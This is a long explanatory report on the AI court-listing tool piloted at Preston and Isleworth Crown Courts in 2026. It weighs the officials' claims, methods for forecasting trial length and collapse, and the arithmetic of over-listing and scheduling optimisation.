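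No one gave a figure for the effect of any of these functions, though Lammy gave figures for other parts of the programme. He said that extra investment would lower the projected 2035 backlog of around 200,000 cases to roughly 174,000, and that structural reform would lower it to about 87,000. He said only that efficiency measures, which include the listing tool, would allow the courts to "really bear down on the caseload". He also said that Justice Transcribe, an AI note-taking tool for probation officers, had saved more than 25,000 hours. That tool had been in use for months, while the listing tool was only starting its pilots, so the lack of results in February is not surprising, but ministers did not set a target for the listing tool either.

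### Judges or listing officers, paper or spreadsheets

In the speech, Lammy described the tool as being for judges. In the written statement, he said its information would go to listing officers, but also that it could support judges' decisions and ease their burden. The press followed the speech. Computer Weekly called J-AI an assistant for judges, and the New Law Journal's *Fast lanes, J-AI & strategic listing to speed up justice* (2026) reported that judges "will be offered" it. Sackman said it would support "judges and their teams", which is probably the most accurate description. The listing officer works on the diary all day and would have the most use for a forecast, while the Resident Judge remains responsible for the result.

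It still matters in practice whether judges or listing officers use the tool. If the tool predicts three days for a trial and a judge has confirmed an estimate of five, a judge who sees the prediction can reconsider the estimate immediately. A listing officer may not shorten a confirmed estimate and would have to take the matter back to the judge. A tool that only listing officers use could therefore create extra questions for judges, at least at first, even though Lammy expects it to reduce their workload.

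The accounts also differ on what the courts use now. Lammy spoke of "basic spreadsheets" at the Microsoft event, but the written statement and press release refer to "pen and paper". Both descriptions may be accurate if practice varies between courts or within them. *Scheduling and listing*, an HMCTS case study of an earlier online scheduling tool, reports that courts often used paper diaries, disconnected spreadsheets and basic calendars before that tool arrived. Lammy's remarks suggest that some Crown Court centres were still working this way in 2026.

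How courts kept their old diaries affects what a new tool can learn from. A court that has kept its diary on paper may have no usable record of how often it moved a trial or what it listed in its place. Hearing outcomes are easier to recover, because the ministry already publishes statistics on hearing times and failed trials, so digital records of those must exist.

It is also unclear whether the listing tool would replace the paper diary. A listing officer could write the tool's forecasts in the diary and keep booking cases there. To end the use of paper, HMCTS would need software that staff use to book courtrooms. In the written statement, Lammy expected Leveson's recommendations together, including the national framework, to bring about the move to a "national, digital and data-led listing process". In the speech, he made much the same promise about the rollout of J-AI alone.

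### The NHS connection

Lammy said in the speech that J-AI was based on technology that the NHS already used to work faster and shorten waiting times. Taken literally, this means that the listing tool contains part of an NHS system. The written statement says only that the ministry was learning from NHS innovation and technology. Sackman said that the tool "harnesses technology and thinking that has become commonplace in our NHS", which could mean anything from shared code to a shared idea. The press release does not mention the NHS.

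None of these accounts identifies the NHS system. The ministry comes closest to describing it on its scheduling page, where it says that the health service uses AI to plan the work of surgical teams, based on staff availability, operating room capacity and patient priorities, and that the schedule updates itself after a cancellation. The ministry calls this a "proven success" there, but names no hospital and gives no results. There are published studies of hospital prediction tools, but without the system's name nobody can tell which of them, if any, apply to it.

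The surgical example also only partly matches the announced tool. The surgical system arranges people and rooms, whereas the only function Lammy mentioned in both of his accounts is forecasting how long a case will take. Hospitals face a similar problem, since an operation that overruns delays the next patient, as an overrunning trial delays the next defendant. But a surgical team works for one hospital, which can tell its members where to be. The court in the burglary case has to coordinate two independent barristers, several witnesses and a prison van, and the defendant may plead guilty that morning.

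Officials have said equally little about who built the tool. The judiciary and the Ministry of Justice both describe the work as HMCTS's, and neither the announcement nor the Explorer's entry on listing names an outside supplier. Lammy gave the speech at a Microsoft event, which is not evidence that Microsoft was involved. Elsewhere in the Explorer, the ministry names Microsoft's engineers as partners in a different project, on investigations by the Office of the Public Guardian.

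The cost of the tool is also unpublished. Lammy announced more than £12 million of additional funding for the ministry's AI work in 2026/27, and spoke of "putting this powerful tool, finally, into the hands of staff". The "powerful tool" is AI in general, and he mentions J-AI only much later in the speech, so the £12 million does not show the cost of J-AI.

The "AI" could be a statistical formula that predicts trial length from the offence and the number of defendants, or a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that reads the case papers. The Explorer uses the terms "advanced analytics" and "data-driven approaches", which sounds more like the former, though officials use such terms loosely. Details may appear in an entry under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the government's format for telling the public how its algorithmic tools work. On 24 September 2026,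 seven months after the announcement, the entry for the listing work was still "in progress". Seven other projects in the Explorer had the same status, including Justice Transcribe, which had already reached more than 12,000 probation officers.

### The condition for a national rollout

Lammy said, "If the pilot is successful, we will begin a national rollout as soon as ..." He did not say how long the pilot would last, what would count as success or who would judge it. By September the ministry's wording was more cautious. The Explorer says the pilots will help assess the practical benefits and inform "potential wider rollout".

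Whether the tool is judged a success could depend on the measure used. It might forecast trial lengths better than lawyers do and still leave the number of completed cases unchanged, if no barristers are available for the days it frees. A fall in ineffective trials could also mislead, because a court can achieve one just by over-listing less. Leveson recommended that the government and the judiciary evaluate the main reforms from the outset, using a specialist team and a clear record of how the courts were performing beforehand. For the listing tool, that would have required figures from Preston and Isleworth before staff there began to use it.

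Expectations were lower outside the government. Richard Atkinson, a former president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, told the New Law Journal that AI was not "a silver bullet" for the justice system. Sackman was enthusiastic about the tool but used almost the same words about technology at the conference.

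## Predicting how long a trial will last and whether it will go ahead

The functions that Lammy and Baroness Carr described depend on forecasting how many days a trial will take and whether it will start on its scheduled date. Lawyers, judges and listing officers already make both forecasts from experience. The listing tool is supposed to add forecasts calculated from data.

Officials have not explained how the tool makes its forecasts or which databases it uses. When an MP asked how the ministry would prevent AI from causing listing errors, Sackman (2026), in *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, replied that people would keep oversight of the tools and that any wider use would include ways to find and correct mistakes. The reply does not cover the tool's data or method. Researchers have published methods for making similar forecasts for hospitals and for courts abroad. HMCTS may be using the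 same methods, but it has not confirmed any of them.

### How lawyers estimate a trial

For the burglary trial, the barristers would go through the witnesses on each side, guess how long each will take to question, and add time for legal argument, speeches, the judge's summing-up and the jury's deliberations. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance Note No.5 Guidance for Practitioners* (2026) also tells them to consider the number of defendants, expert evidence, interpreters, intermediaries, video links and any defendants without a lawyer. An interpreter, for example, may have to repeat every question and answer in another language. Under the judiciary's *Practice Direction on Listing in the Criminal Courts* (2026), the court reviews the estimate at each hearing before the trial.

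The defence barrister knows which prosecution witnesses to challenge, and a computer could hardly learn this from court records. But lawyers usually give the first estimate of a trial's length at the plea hearing, often more than a year before the trial. Some of the evidence may still be missing then, and a different barrister may later conduct the case.

The new rules may also push some estimates upwards. An estimate of more than five days puts a case in a priority tier whose trials normally get a Fixed Date, so a lawyer who wants a firm date has a reason to say six days instead of five. The Judiciary of England and Wales warns practitioners not to pad their estimates or make them unrealistically short.

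There seem to be no published national figures on how often Crown Court estimates of trial length are wrong, or by how much. Lammy complained of lawyers "tied up in trials that overrun" but gave no number. The Institute for Government, a think tank, says average trial length has risen 12% since 2016. Someone still using 2016 trial lengths would allow five days for a trial that now takes 5.6, which is a manageable error. Differences between individual trials probably cause much more error.

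HMCTS could measure the error by comparing the number of days each trial took with the estimate a judge confirmed. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the tool's forecasts are better than the lawyers' estimates.

### Learning from past trials

Developers usually build a forecasting model from a table of finished trials, with one row per trial. The columns record what the court knew beforehand, such as the offence, the number of defendants and witnesses, and whether there would be experts or interpreters. A final column records how many days the trial took. A program then looks for patterns that connect what the court knew with the trial's length.

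One common method, the decision tree, sorts trials by a series of yes-or-no questions. It might first separate trials with one defendant from those with several, then those with expert evidence from those without. At each step the program picks the question that best groups trials of similar length. A single tree is crude, so a method called gradient boosting adds many small trees one after another, each correcting part of the earlier trees' error.

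The model can use the same data to give a probability for each possible length instead of a single number. Suppose the burglary trial resembles 100 earlier trials, of which 50 took three days, 30 took five and 20 took eight. The model can then give it a 50% chance of taking three days, a 30% chance of five and a 20% chance of eight. The mean is 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.6 days, although none of the 100 trials lasted 4.6 days.

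| Days booked | Chance of overrunning | Average overrun, in days | Average days left empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 1.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0% | 0 | 3.4 |

The averages in the table cover all such trials, including those that finish on time. Three-day and five-day bookings both miss the true length by 1.6 days on average, so a developer who looked only at average error would see no difference between them. But a three-day booking disrupts the next case half the time, and a five-day booking does so only one time in five.

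The best choice depends on how much harm an overrun does. Booking five days instead of three reduces the overrun by one day on average and adds one empty day, which is worthwhile if a day of overrun does more harm than an empty day. Booking eight days instead of five removes the remaining 0.6 days of overrun but adds 2.4 empty days, so it is worthwhile only if a day of overrun does more than four times as much harm as an empty day. Short hearings can fill some of the empty days, so the longer bookings waste less time than the table suggests. If the tool gave the listing officer only the figure of 4.6 days, the officer could not make these comparisons.

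A range is also easier to update. If the trial starts on Monday and is still running on Thursday morning, it can no longer be a three-day trial. The chances become 60% for five days and 40% for eight, and the mean rises from 4.6 to 6.2. The listing officer could use the new estimate to warn the witnesses due the following Monday.

To test a range, developers compare the predicted chances with how often the events happen. Among trials given a 20% chance of running past five days, about one in five should do so. If half do, the model underestimates the chance of a long trial, and courts that rely on it will book too little time.

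The test also has to resemble real use, so the model should have only the information that a court would have had at the time. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026), which forecasts how civil cases end, compares each case only with others that had finished before it began. In a test on trials, it would be easy to give the model later information by mistake, such as the final number of witnesses. The lawyers may expect nine witnesses at the plea hearing, but only four come to court because the two sides agree the rest of the evidence. A model trained on the final number would do well in tests and worse in practice, because nobody knows that number when the judge sets the date.

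### Results from hospitals and other courts

Hospitals have a similar problem with operations. The results below come from outside the NHS, so they cannot confirm the ministry's claims about the technology behind the listing tool. They do give some idea of how much a model can improve on existing forecasts.

*Development and Evaluation of an Operative Case Length Prediction Model* covers 55,495 operations by 299 surgeons at an American hospital between January 2022 and April 2024. The researchers trained their model on 46,767 operations and tested it on 8,728 later ones, using only information available at least a day before surgery. Its average error was 39.6 minutes, 24% lower than the 51.8 minutes for the forecast built into the hospital's records system. A second measure, which gives extra weight to large errors, fell by a third, so the model was particularly good at avoiding large errors.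 But it predicted only 213 more operations to within half an hour than the existing forecast did, or 2.4% of the test cases.

Other gains are also modest. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Operating Room Management* includes a 2019 study by Bartek and colleagues of 14,345 operations at one American centre. Models for individual surgeons raised the share of forecasts within 10% of the actual time from 32% to 39%. Only 45% of the models in the study were at least as accurate as the hospital's schedulers, although half of the best models' forecasts were within 10% of the actual time. Nobody had tested the models at another hospital.

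A second review, *Machine learning models to predict surgical case duration*, compares such models with the methods hospitals already use. In ear, nose and throat surgery, Miller and colleagues reduced the typical error by 17% compared with using historical averages. Witvoet and colleagues' forecasts explained 53% of the variation in operating times, up from 49%. Both improvements were statistically significant, but someone planning a day's operations would hardly notice the second.

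The existing alternatives to these models were often weak. Riahi, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving preoperative prediction of surgery duration* that some hospitals average the durations of the last five operations of the same kind, while others ask the surgeon. Courts already ask the lawyers who will conduct the trial, so it may be harder for a court model to improve on the existing method, unless the lawyers' estimates turn out to be poor.

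Courts also have far fewer cases to learn from. About 13,200 Crown Court trials went ahead on the day in 2025, and the American hospital performed that many operations in about seven months. Those trials average roughly 170 for each of the 77 centres. Preston's records alone would include very few long fraud trials, so HMCTS would probably have to train a model on records from many courts. The model might then miss local differences, such as one court often starting late because prisoners arrive from a distant jail.

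Research on courts themselves is less directly relevant. *Predicting delays in Indian lower courts using AutoML and Decision Forests* (Bhatnagar and Huchhanavar, 2023) used 4.2 million cases filed in 2010 in more than 7,000 courts, with their outcomes over the next ten years. The best model classified 81.4% of cases correctly using details available at filing, such as the court, judge, subject and parties. It predicted how long a case would stay open, which depends heavily on the queue, rather than how many days it would spend in a courtroom. The accuracy figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how common delay was. If 80% of the cases had been delayed, a program that labelled every case "delayed" would have scored almost as well.

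No one seems to have published a test of a model that predicts how many days a Crown Court trial will last. The evidence for this part of the listing tool is therefore indirect and comes from hospitals, where similar methods usually predict more accurately than simple averages, often by a fifth or less. If lawyers' estimates are now wrong by one day on average, an improvement of that size would reduce the error by about a fifth of a day per trial. That could be useful over a year, but the list would still be unreliable.

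### Whether the trial will go ahead

An accurate estimate of a trial's length is little use if the trial never starts. If the trial in the example had the average 44% chance of going ahead, its expected use of trial time would be only about two days (0.44 × 4.6). But a court cannot sensibly book two days, because the trial will need either several days or almost none. The listing officer also needs to know how likely the trial is to go ahead.

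The court also needs more than a single probability that the trial will fail, because it should respond differently to different kinds of failure. It should arrange a substitute trial if a guilty plea is likely, and press the prosecution if evidence is missing. A model could give separate probabilities for an effective, a cracked and an ineffective trial, much as *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* gives a probability for each of three ways a civil case can end. The model in that paper also makes a new forecast whenever someone files a document.

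Hospitals have tried forecasting in stages too. *Machine Learning for the Prediction of Procedural Case Durations* predicts a procedure's length when staff schedule it, when the patient arrives in the room and when the procedure starts. A court might usefully make forecasts at the plea hearing, at the Case Progression Meeting and on the day before the trial. A warning on the day before is likely to be more accurate than one at the plea hearing, when little information is available, but it leaves almost no time to find a replacement trial.

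Courts and other agencies already have records that could help.

| Record | What it could indicate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of Trial Readiness | Missing evidence or unfinished disclosure | Lawyers may file it late or overstate how ready they are |
| Request for an advance indication of sentence | A likely guilty plea | Many defendants plead guilty without asking for one |
| Witness availability, from the prosecution and Witness Care Unit | An absent witness | A frightened witness may withdraw on the morning |
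| Defendant's attendance at earlier hearings | An absent defendant | It does not cover late prison vans |
| Barristers' other bookings | No lawyer available | Courts may not have access to their diaries |

Each of these is a plausible source, but officials have not named any of them as an input to the listing tool.

The certificate is probably the easiest to use. Wood Green Crown Court's *Wood Green Listing Policy* (2024) required both sides to upload one to the Digital Case System, the online store for Crown Court case papers, 28 days before the trial. If nobody filed a certificate, or if it raised a problem, the court would list the case for a video hearing. A model would improve on that rule if it could distinguish cases where a missing certificate means the case is in trouble from those where a solicitor is only behind with the paperwork.

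Poor compliance makes that distinction harder to draw. In July 2026 the Judiciary of England and Wales reported that a working group had found "uneven and inconsistent" compliance with the principles of Better Case Management, the courts' scheme for preparing cases. If some lawyers routinely miss deadlines but still arrive ready, a late document is only weak evidence that a trial won't go ahead.

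Guilty pleas are also hard to predict. A defendant can ask for a Goodyear indication, in which the judge states the maximum sentence for a guilty plea at that stage. Such a request strongly suggests that a plea is possible. But the judiciary says defendants now seek these indications much less often, because sentencing guidelines let lawyers predict the sentence. Many defendants who are about to plead guilty will therefore make no such request, and a defence lawyer cannot reveal a client's private intentions to improve a forecast.

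Even a good model also raises many false alarms when the event it predicts is rare. Absent defendants accounted for about 200 of the 7,006 listed trials in late 2025, or 29 in every 1,000. Suppose a model correctly flags 80% of those absences and wrongly flags 10% of the other trials. For every 1,000 trials, it would find 23 of the 29 absences but raise 97 false alarms, so about four out of five warnings would be wrong. That might be acceptable if a warning leads to a phone call to the defendant's solicitor, but it would be a poor reason to take a trial out of the list.

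Some important causes of ineffective trials are outside the case file. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Productivity in the Crown Court* (2025) treats ineffective trials as symptoms of wider problems, including shortages of lawyers and late prisoner transport, and finds that their increase had a relatively modest effect on the backlog. A model that used only the court's own papers would miss many of these failures. Adding prison transport data could help it predict more of them, but someone would still have to arrange earlier transport to prevent late arrivals.

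It is unclear how much of this the listing tool attempts. In June 2026 a government press release, *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, said judges were "already planning to use" an AI tool to identify trial-ready cases and group similar hearings. The pilots at Preston and Isleworth had been running for months by then, so the press release may refer to a later version of the listing tool or to a different one.

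### Where past cases mislead

All these methods depend on past cases being well recorded and future cases resembling them, and neither can be safely assumed in the Crown Court.

The records have gaps. Leveson's *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts Overview* describes old computer systems that work badly together across the police, prosecutors, courts and prisons, and recommends better data. According to a report on AI in tribunals covered by the Law Gazette, the accuracy of AI scheduling depends on the quality and completeness of historical data. The report found that HMCTS did not seem to collect systematic information on why people withdraw their appeals. The Crown Court, by contrast, does record reasons for failed trials, but if staff record a trial displaced by an overrun as over-listed, the model will learn the wrong cause.

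Old estimates are another problem because those from Greater Manchester exclude the jury's deliberations, while those made under the new rules include them. If HMCTS combined the two without adjustment, the model could treat the difference as unusual optimism among Manchester's lawyers, or as a general rise in estimates in October 2026. The Practice Direction allows the Senior Presiding Judge to require listing information in a standard, structured form. That could eventually provide cleaner data, but a record of finished trials would take time to build up.

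Very long trials are too rare for a model to learn much about them. At five hours of evidence and argument a day, the median contested fraud trial takes about four days, but a few very long ones raise the mean to about twelve. The model may have only a handful of these to learn from, each long for different reasons. A well-designed tool would give a very wide range for such a trial, or leave the estimate to the judge and lawyers.

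Even complete records go out of date. According to the National Audit Office, courts cancelled 71 trials on the day in 2019 because no lawyer was available, or 0.3% of the total. In 2023 they cancelled 1,436 for this reason, or 5.0%. A model trained on 2019 data would have underestimated this risk in 2023, while one trained on data from 2022, when barristers went on strike, could have overestimated it.

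Changes in the law can have the same effect. Lammy said that more than 3,000 new criminal offences had been created since 1997, and a newly created offence has no past trials. The government also still wants judges to try complex fraud cases without a jury. The Leveson review predicted that judge-only trials would be at least 20% shorter, though for a broader group of less serious cases. If complex fraud trials became 20% shorter, a model trained on jury trials would predict ten weeks for a case that needed eight. It would also have the fewest examples of these cases.

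The forecasts can also change what they predict. The Practice Direction requires the parties to manage a trial so that it finishes within its estimate. If a tool predicts four days and the judge holds the lawyers to four, the trial may take four days partly because of the forecast. But if the tool flags a missing forensic report and the trial goes ahead because the judge chased it, the court's records will show an effective trial and the warning will look like a mistake. A model retrained on those records would gradually stop giving its most useful warnings, unless staff recorded what they did in response.

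## Turning predictions into a court list

Even with a perfect forecast that the burglary trial will last five days, the listing officer still has to find five days, a courtroom and a judge for it, and fit it around every other case at that court. Computer programs can help through optimisation, which means searching the possible lists for the one with the best score. Officials have not said that the listing tool does this, but several of the functions they have described would be steps towards it.

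### Fitting cases to judges, rooms and days

An optimisation program treats every possible booking as a yes-or-no choice, recording a 1 if a given burglary trial starts in Courtroom 3 on a given Monday and a 0 if it does not. It rules out combinations of bookings that break the court's constraints. Each trial must start exactly once, and a courtroom can hold only one trial at a time. The program must also account for custody time limits, judges' authorisations, courtroom equipment and the dates when witnesses, lawyers and interpreters are free, as listing officers already do.

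*End-to-End Optimization and Learning of Fair Court Schedules* (2024) uses a very simple version of the scheduling problem, with as many time slots as defendants and exactly one slot for each. Ten defendants can be arranged in about 3.6 million ways, and twenty in more than two billion billion. Optimisation software can often find the best arrangement without checking them all. The Crown Court's constraints rule out most arrangements, and in a bad week they may rule out every one, so that someone has to decide which constraint to relax.

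Giving each case the best slot available when it arrives can produce a poor list overall. *SMaRT* (2026) examines this problem in Kenya, where courts assign cases to mediators who have limited capacity and may take only certain kinds of dispute. If the best mediator is the only one qualified for some cases, it can be better to give a case that others could handle to one of them. Similarly, if a Crown Court judge authorised to try rape cases is given a burglary trial, a rape trial might be left without a judge.

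The program in *SMaRT* plans for future cases by adding imaginary "shadow cases", based on the kinds of case likely to arrive. It must assign every real case but may leave shadow cases unassigned. A Crown Court program could use the same method to keep room for urgent custody trials, though some of the reserved time would go unused if none arrived.

### What counts as a good list

The program also needs a way to score lists. *Court scheduling*, a teaching example, schedules eight hearings in three courtrooms over four weeks. It multiplies each hearing's delay past its deadline by a weight (3 for criminal cases, 2 for civil and 1 for family) and looks for the list with the lowest total.

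Changing the weights can change the order of the list even if the forecasts stay the same. Suppose the five-day burglary trial should finish by day 5 and a ten-day robbery trial by day 10, but there is only one courtroom. The robbery finishes five days late if the burglary goes first, and the burglary finishes ten days late if the robbery goes first, so with equal weights the burglary should go first. If a day's delay to the robbery counts three times as much, the total weighted delay is 15 with the burglary first and 10 with the robbery first, so the robbery should go first.

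A program that only minimises a total may also give one person a terrible date because that suits everyone else. *End-to-End Optimization and Learning of Fair Court Schedules* deals with this by giving more weight to the people the list serves worst. With three defendants, the worst-served person's score has a weight of 1, the next two-thirds and the best-served one-third. If one list suits the three defendants 9, 9 and 0 out of ten and another suits them 5, 5 and 5, the first has the higher unweighted total, at 18 against 15. But the weighted totals are 9 and 10, so the program chooses the second list.

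Leveson recommended that the national listing framework include a definitive list of factors with "an objective weighting" for each, according to the text reproduced by the Judiciary of England and Wales. An optimisation program would need a similar list. But no data can show how many months of waiting for a child witness should count as much as one month in custody for a defendant, so someone has to choose that number.

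### Two trials for one courtroom

A simple objective for a Crown Court list is to keep courtrooms in use while turning away as few trials as possible. These aims conflict when a court lists two trials for the same room.

If a court lists two trials for the same room and each has a 50% chance of being ready, neither will be ready 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and the room will sit idle. Both will be ready another 25% of the time, and the court will have to turn one away. Exactly one will be ready the remaining 50% of the time. A 50% chance is realistic for the Crown Court, where 44% of listed trials went ahead in late 2025 and over-listing displaced about another 7%, most of which were presumably ready.

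The best number of trials to list depends on how bad it is to turn one away, compared with leaving the room empty.

| Trials listed for one room | Chance the room stands idle | Average number turned away | Best choice if turning one trial away is as bad as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | more than one idle room |
| 2 | 25% | 0.25 | between a third of an idle room and one |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.63 | between a seventh and a third of an idle room |

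A court that considers only its own costs will probably list too many cases, because witnesses and lawyers bear much of the cost of a wasted journey. The Law Gazette reported a similar dispute in the county court, which hears civil claims, where the government defended over-listing as necessary and rejected a call to reimburse people for the legal, travel and subsistence costs it causes.

Forecasts can reduce both idle courtrooms and trials turned away without changing the number of trials listed. Suppose half of a court's trials have a 90% chance of being ready and the other half have a 10% chance. If the listing officer cannot tell them apart and assigns two at random to each courtroom, some rooms get two trials that are likely to be ready, and one has to be turned away 81% of the time. Others get two that are unlikely to be ready and stand idle 81% of the time. Across all the rooms, including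 those with one of each, both figures average 25%. If the tool identifies which trials are likely to be ready, and the officer pairs each with an unlikely one, both figures fall to 9% (0.9 × 0.1).

That is a large improvement, but the same forecasts support an even simpler list. If the strong trial is listed alone, the room is idle 10% of the time and the trial never has to be turned away. Adding the weak trial fills an otherwise idle room only 1% of the time, when the strong one fails and the weak one is ready. 9% of the time, it brings a second set of people to court only to be turned away. It may be better to find out why the second trial is weak. If the defendant is likely to plead guilty, the case may need only a short hearing, though some defendants will not plead until a trial is imminent.

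The benefit also shrinks quickly when forecasts are less certain. If the tool can only sort trials into those with a 70% chance of going ahead and those with a 30% chance, pairing one of each leaves a 21% chance that both go ahead and a 21% chance that neither does, which is not much better than 25%.

All these calculations assume that one trial's failure doesn't affect the other's chance of failing. In practice, one late prison van could delay both defendants. If two 50% trials always failed together, the courtroom would be idle half the time and the court would turn a trial away the other half. With a 90% and 10% pair, each of these problems would occur at most 10% of the time, however closely the outcomes were linked, because the stronger trial fails only 10% of the time and the weaker one is ready only 10% of the time.

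### Sharing trials between courtrooms

Courts can also reduce both kinds of waste without forecasts by deciding late which courtroom each trial will use. The table again assumes that each trial has an independent 50% chance of being ready and the court lists two trials per room, but now any trial can use any room.

| Courtrooms sharing a list | Trials listed | Average share of rooms idle |
|---|---|---|
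| 1 | 2 | 25% |
| 2 | 4 | 19% |
| 5 | 10 | 12% |
| 10 | 20 | 9% |

The number of trials turned away per room falls by the same amount. Ten courtrooms sharing a list therefore do about as well without forecasts as one courtroom does with the 90% and 10% pair. Using rooms flexibly might provide some of the benefit that ministers expect from AI, so a fair test of the listing tool should compare it with a court that already does this.

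Real courts would gain less than the table suggests, because many trials need a particular judge or room, and a late prison van could affect all ten rooms at once. Larger courts should still have an advantage over small ones. The new listing rules allow several Crown Court centres to combine their capacity, which could give smaller courts some of the same benefit, but witnesses might have to travel to another town.

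The Provincial Court of British Columbia's *Early impact of new Trial Scheduling processes* describes a real system of this kind, which the court began to introduce in stages in 2013. Airport-style screens show people which courtroom their trial will use as soon as staff have decided. The court reported better communication between lawyers and case managers before trial dates, but thought it was still early to draw conclusions. It described the benefits in words, so they cannot be compared with the percentages above.

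### Trial-ready cases and Blitz courts

The AI tool described in the June 2026 press release *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* could help build lists by identifying trial-ready cases and grouping similar hearings.

A trial-ready case can fill a gap in the court list. If a five-day trial collapses a fortnight before its date, a program could search the waiting cases for those with complete evidence, available witnesses and an estimated length of five days or less. A listing officer who has to open each file separately may only have time to check a few.

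Grouping cases can be as simple as sorting them by offence, but the name of the offence may not show which group a case belongs in. A London scheme for assaults on emergency workers also covers more serious charges, such as wounding with intent, if the victim was an emergency worker. The name of that charge does not show the victim's job. Software that read the case papers could find such cases more reliably, but officials have not said that the tool reads those papers.

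The London scheme is an example of what ministers call "Blitz courts", which list similar cases together over a short period. Lammy said judges already used the approach regularly in some parts of the country. The Ministry of Justice expects it to prompt earlier guilty pleas and reduce the court time wasted when a case collapses at the last minute.

Both effects are plausible. A defendant whose trial moves from 2029 to next month has less reason to wait before pleading guilty. Similar short trials can also replace one another easily. Suppose a courtroom has five days and a pool of ten one-day trials, each with a 50% chance of being ready. Like the five courtrooms in the table, it would stand idle about 12% of the time, compared with 25% if it fixed two trials for each day. But the people involved in the pooled trials would have to stand by all week. Grouping can also make trials more likely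 to fail together, for example if one prosecutor handles the whole batch and falls ill.

The London courts were due to begin in April 2026 at the Central Criminal Court (the Old Bailey). LCCSA's *Assault emergency worker Pilot Scheme* (2026), a notice from the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association to its members, describes two dedicated courtrooms, one for cases from north London and one for cases from the south. The scheme could bring forward trials with dates as late as 2030. In its notice of 3 April, the association said it expected firms with cases in the April lists to hear early the following week. Some lawyers may therefore have had less than four weeks to prepare for a trial they had expected to be years away. A tool that reliably identified trial-ready cases would help, but nothing published links the listing tool to the London lists.

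The government allocated 500 sitting days to this first batch, according to *Courts*, a parliamentary answer (Sackman, 2026). Two courtrooms sitting every weekday would take almost a year to use them, so the batch may well run into 2027. At the national average of about one completed case per sitting day, the courts would complete about 500 cases, less than 3% of London's open caseload at the end of 2025. They could complete more if the trials are short or many defendants plead guilty.

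The plans for later batches have varied. In February, Lammy mentioned drug possession and commercial burglary. In an answer in March, Sackman listed sentencing cases, breaches and trials with no civilian witnesses. The cases Sackman listed look easier to schedule, because sentencing hearings need no jury, and police witnesses are less likely than members of the public to drop out.

Neither the ministry nor the judges seem to have published results from London. In October the Ministry of Justice's *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026) announced pilots of remote first hearings and up to £5 million for specialist staff to keep cases on track, but it did not mention Blitz courts.

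When results appear, the useful measure will be whether London as a whole completed more cases, not just the Old Bailey, because the judges and barristers there might otherwise have dealt with other cases. In a second answer on the same day in March, Sackman (2026) wrote that such courts aim to increase overall throughput "rather than divert resources from other cases". The unlimited sitting days make that easier, but a barrister at the Old Bailey still cannot work in another court at the same time.

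Choosing similar cases can also conflict with choosing the most urgent ones. The charity Revolving Doors welcomed efforts to reduce delays but was concerned that the government had chosen assaults on emergency workers, reportedly because of the volume of charges. Moving an assault trial forward from 2030 could be efficient but unfair to the people in a more serious case who have waited longer.

### Gains in simulation and in use

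Some studies of court scheduling report gains much larger than a few percentage points. INFORMS's *Court Backlogs Are Clogging the System* (2025), a press release from a journal publisher, describes a study of India's Supreme Court by Bakshi, Randhawa and Kim. Cases there took an average of 275 days to resolve. The researchers estimated that the court could cut this by 65%, to 96 days, without extra judges if its judges spent less of their time on the early stages of cases and more on the later ones.

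The estimate comes from a mathematical model of the queue, and the court has not tried the change. The proposal also concerns how judges divide their time between stages of a case, not which trial gets which courtroom. The researchers suggest that it would suit other appeal courts. Those courts mostly hear lawyers' arguments, so a judge can reorder cases without having to reassemble a jury and witnesses. The result is therefore weak evidence about what better listing could do at Preston.

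MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, used two years of civil court data to build a scheduling model, which is closer to the listing tool's task. The model was based on the type of case, the estimated time and the chance that the case would end before trial. In simulation, the caseload varied less from week to week. That would help a court plan its staffing, but would not necessarily mean that it finished more cases.

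Gains like these tend to shrink when a court uses the method. One reason is that a program searching for the best list will tend to select lists that look good because of forecasting errors. It might pair trials that it rates at 90% and 10% when the true chances are 75% and 25%. The room would then be idle 19% of the time, about twice as often as predicted.

Another reason is that a simulation can move a trial without disrupting anyone. In practice, once a court has published its Firm List, two weeks before the trial week, someone has to telephone witnesses about every change. Those witnesses have already arranged time off work, and some of them will not be available on the new day. A realistic simulation would have to account for their unavailability and penalise the program for each move.

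A tightly packed list also has fewer gaps to absorb an overrun. People may change their behaviour once they know how the list works. For example, if barristers learn that the court usually treats a certain kind of trial as a backup, they may start preparing for it later, which would make it less likely to be ready when needed.

### Information or a proposed list

No published source shows the listing tool drawing up a complete list. Most of the functions that ministers and Baroness Carr described would only supply forecasts or warnings. Lammy went slightly further in his speech when he promised that the tool would identify opportunities to list additional cases, because it could then suggest a particular trial for a particular gap.

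Grouping similar hearings would come closest to proposing a list, since each group could fill one courtroom's day or week. But in June judges were only planning to use a tool to group hearings, and in July the Judiciary of England and Wales said its work with HMCTS on AI for listing decisions was still exploratory.

The Ministry of Justice promotes "automatic optimal scheduling" only on a general web page that does not name the listing tool. HMCTS already has software called ListAssist that automatically lists routine hearings in the civil and family courts and tribunals. In March 2025, HMCTS said only that it might extend its scheduling tools to the Crown Court. Most likely, the tool in the pilots supplies forecasts and perhaps suggestions about individual cases, while listing officers and judges still put the list together.

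HMCTS will have to decide how many empty courtrooms are as bad as one trial turned away if it later lets the tool rank whole lists. Listing officers make that judgement now, mostly without putting a number on it.

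## The listing rules the tool has to fit

On 6 July 2026 the senior judges announced the first national rules for listing criminal cases, according to Solicitor News' *Judiciary introduces new Criminal Court listing framework to reduce delays* (2026). A working group led by Lord Justice Edis wrote the rules as a Practice Direction, which took effect on 1 October. Because the Practice Direction has legal force, HMCTS has to make the listing tool work within it. The pilots at Preston and Isleworth began seven months before the rules took effect, so HMCTS must have designed the first version of the tool around older local practices or a draft of the new rules.

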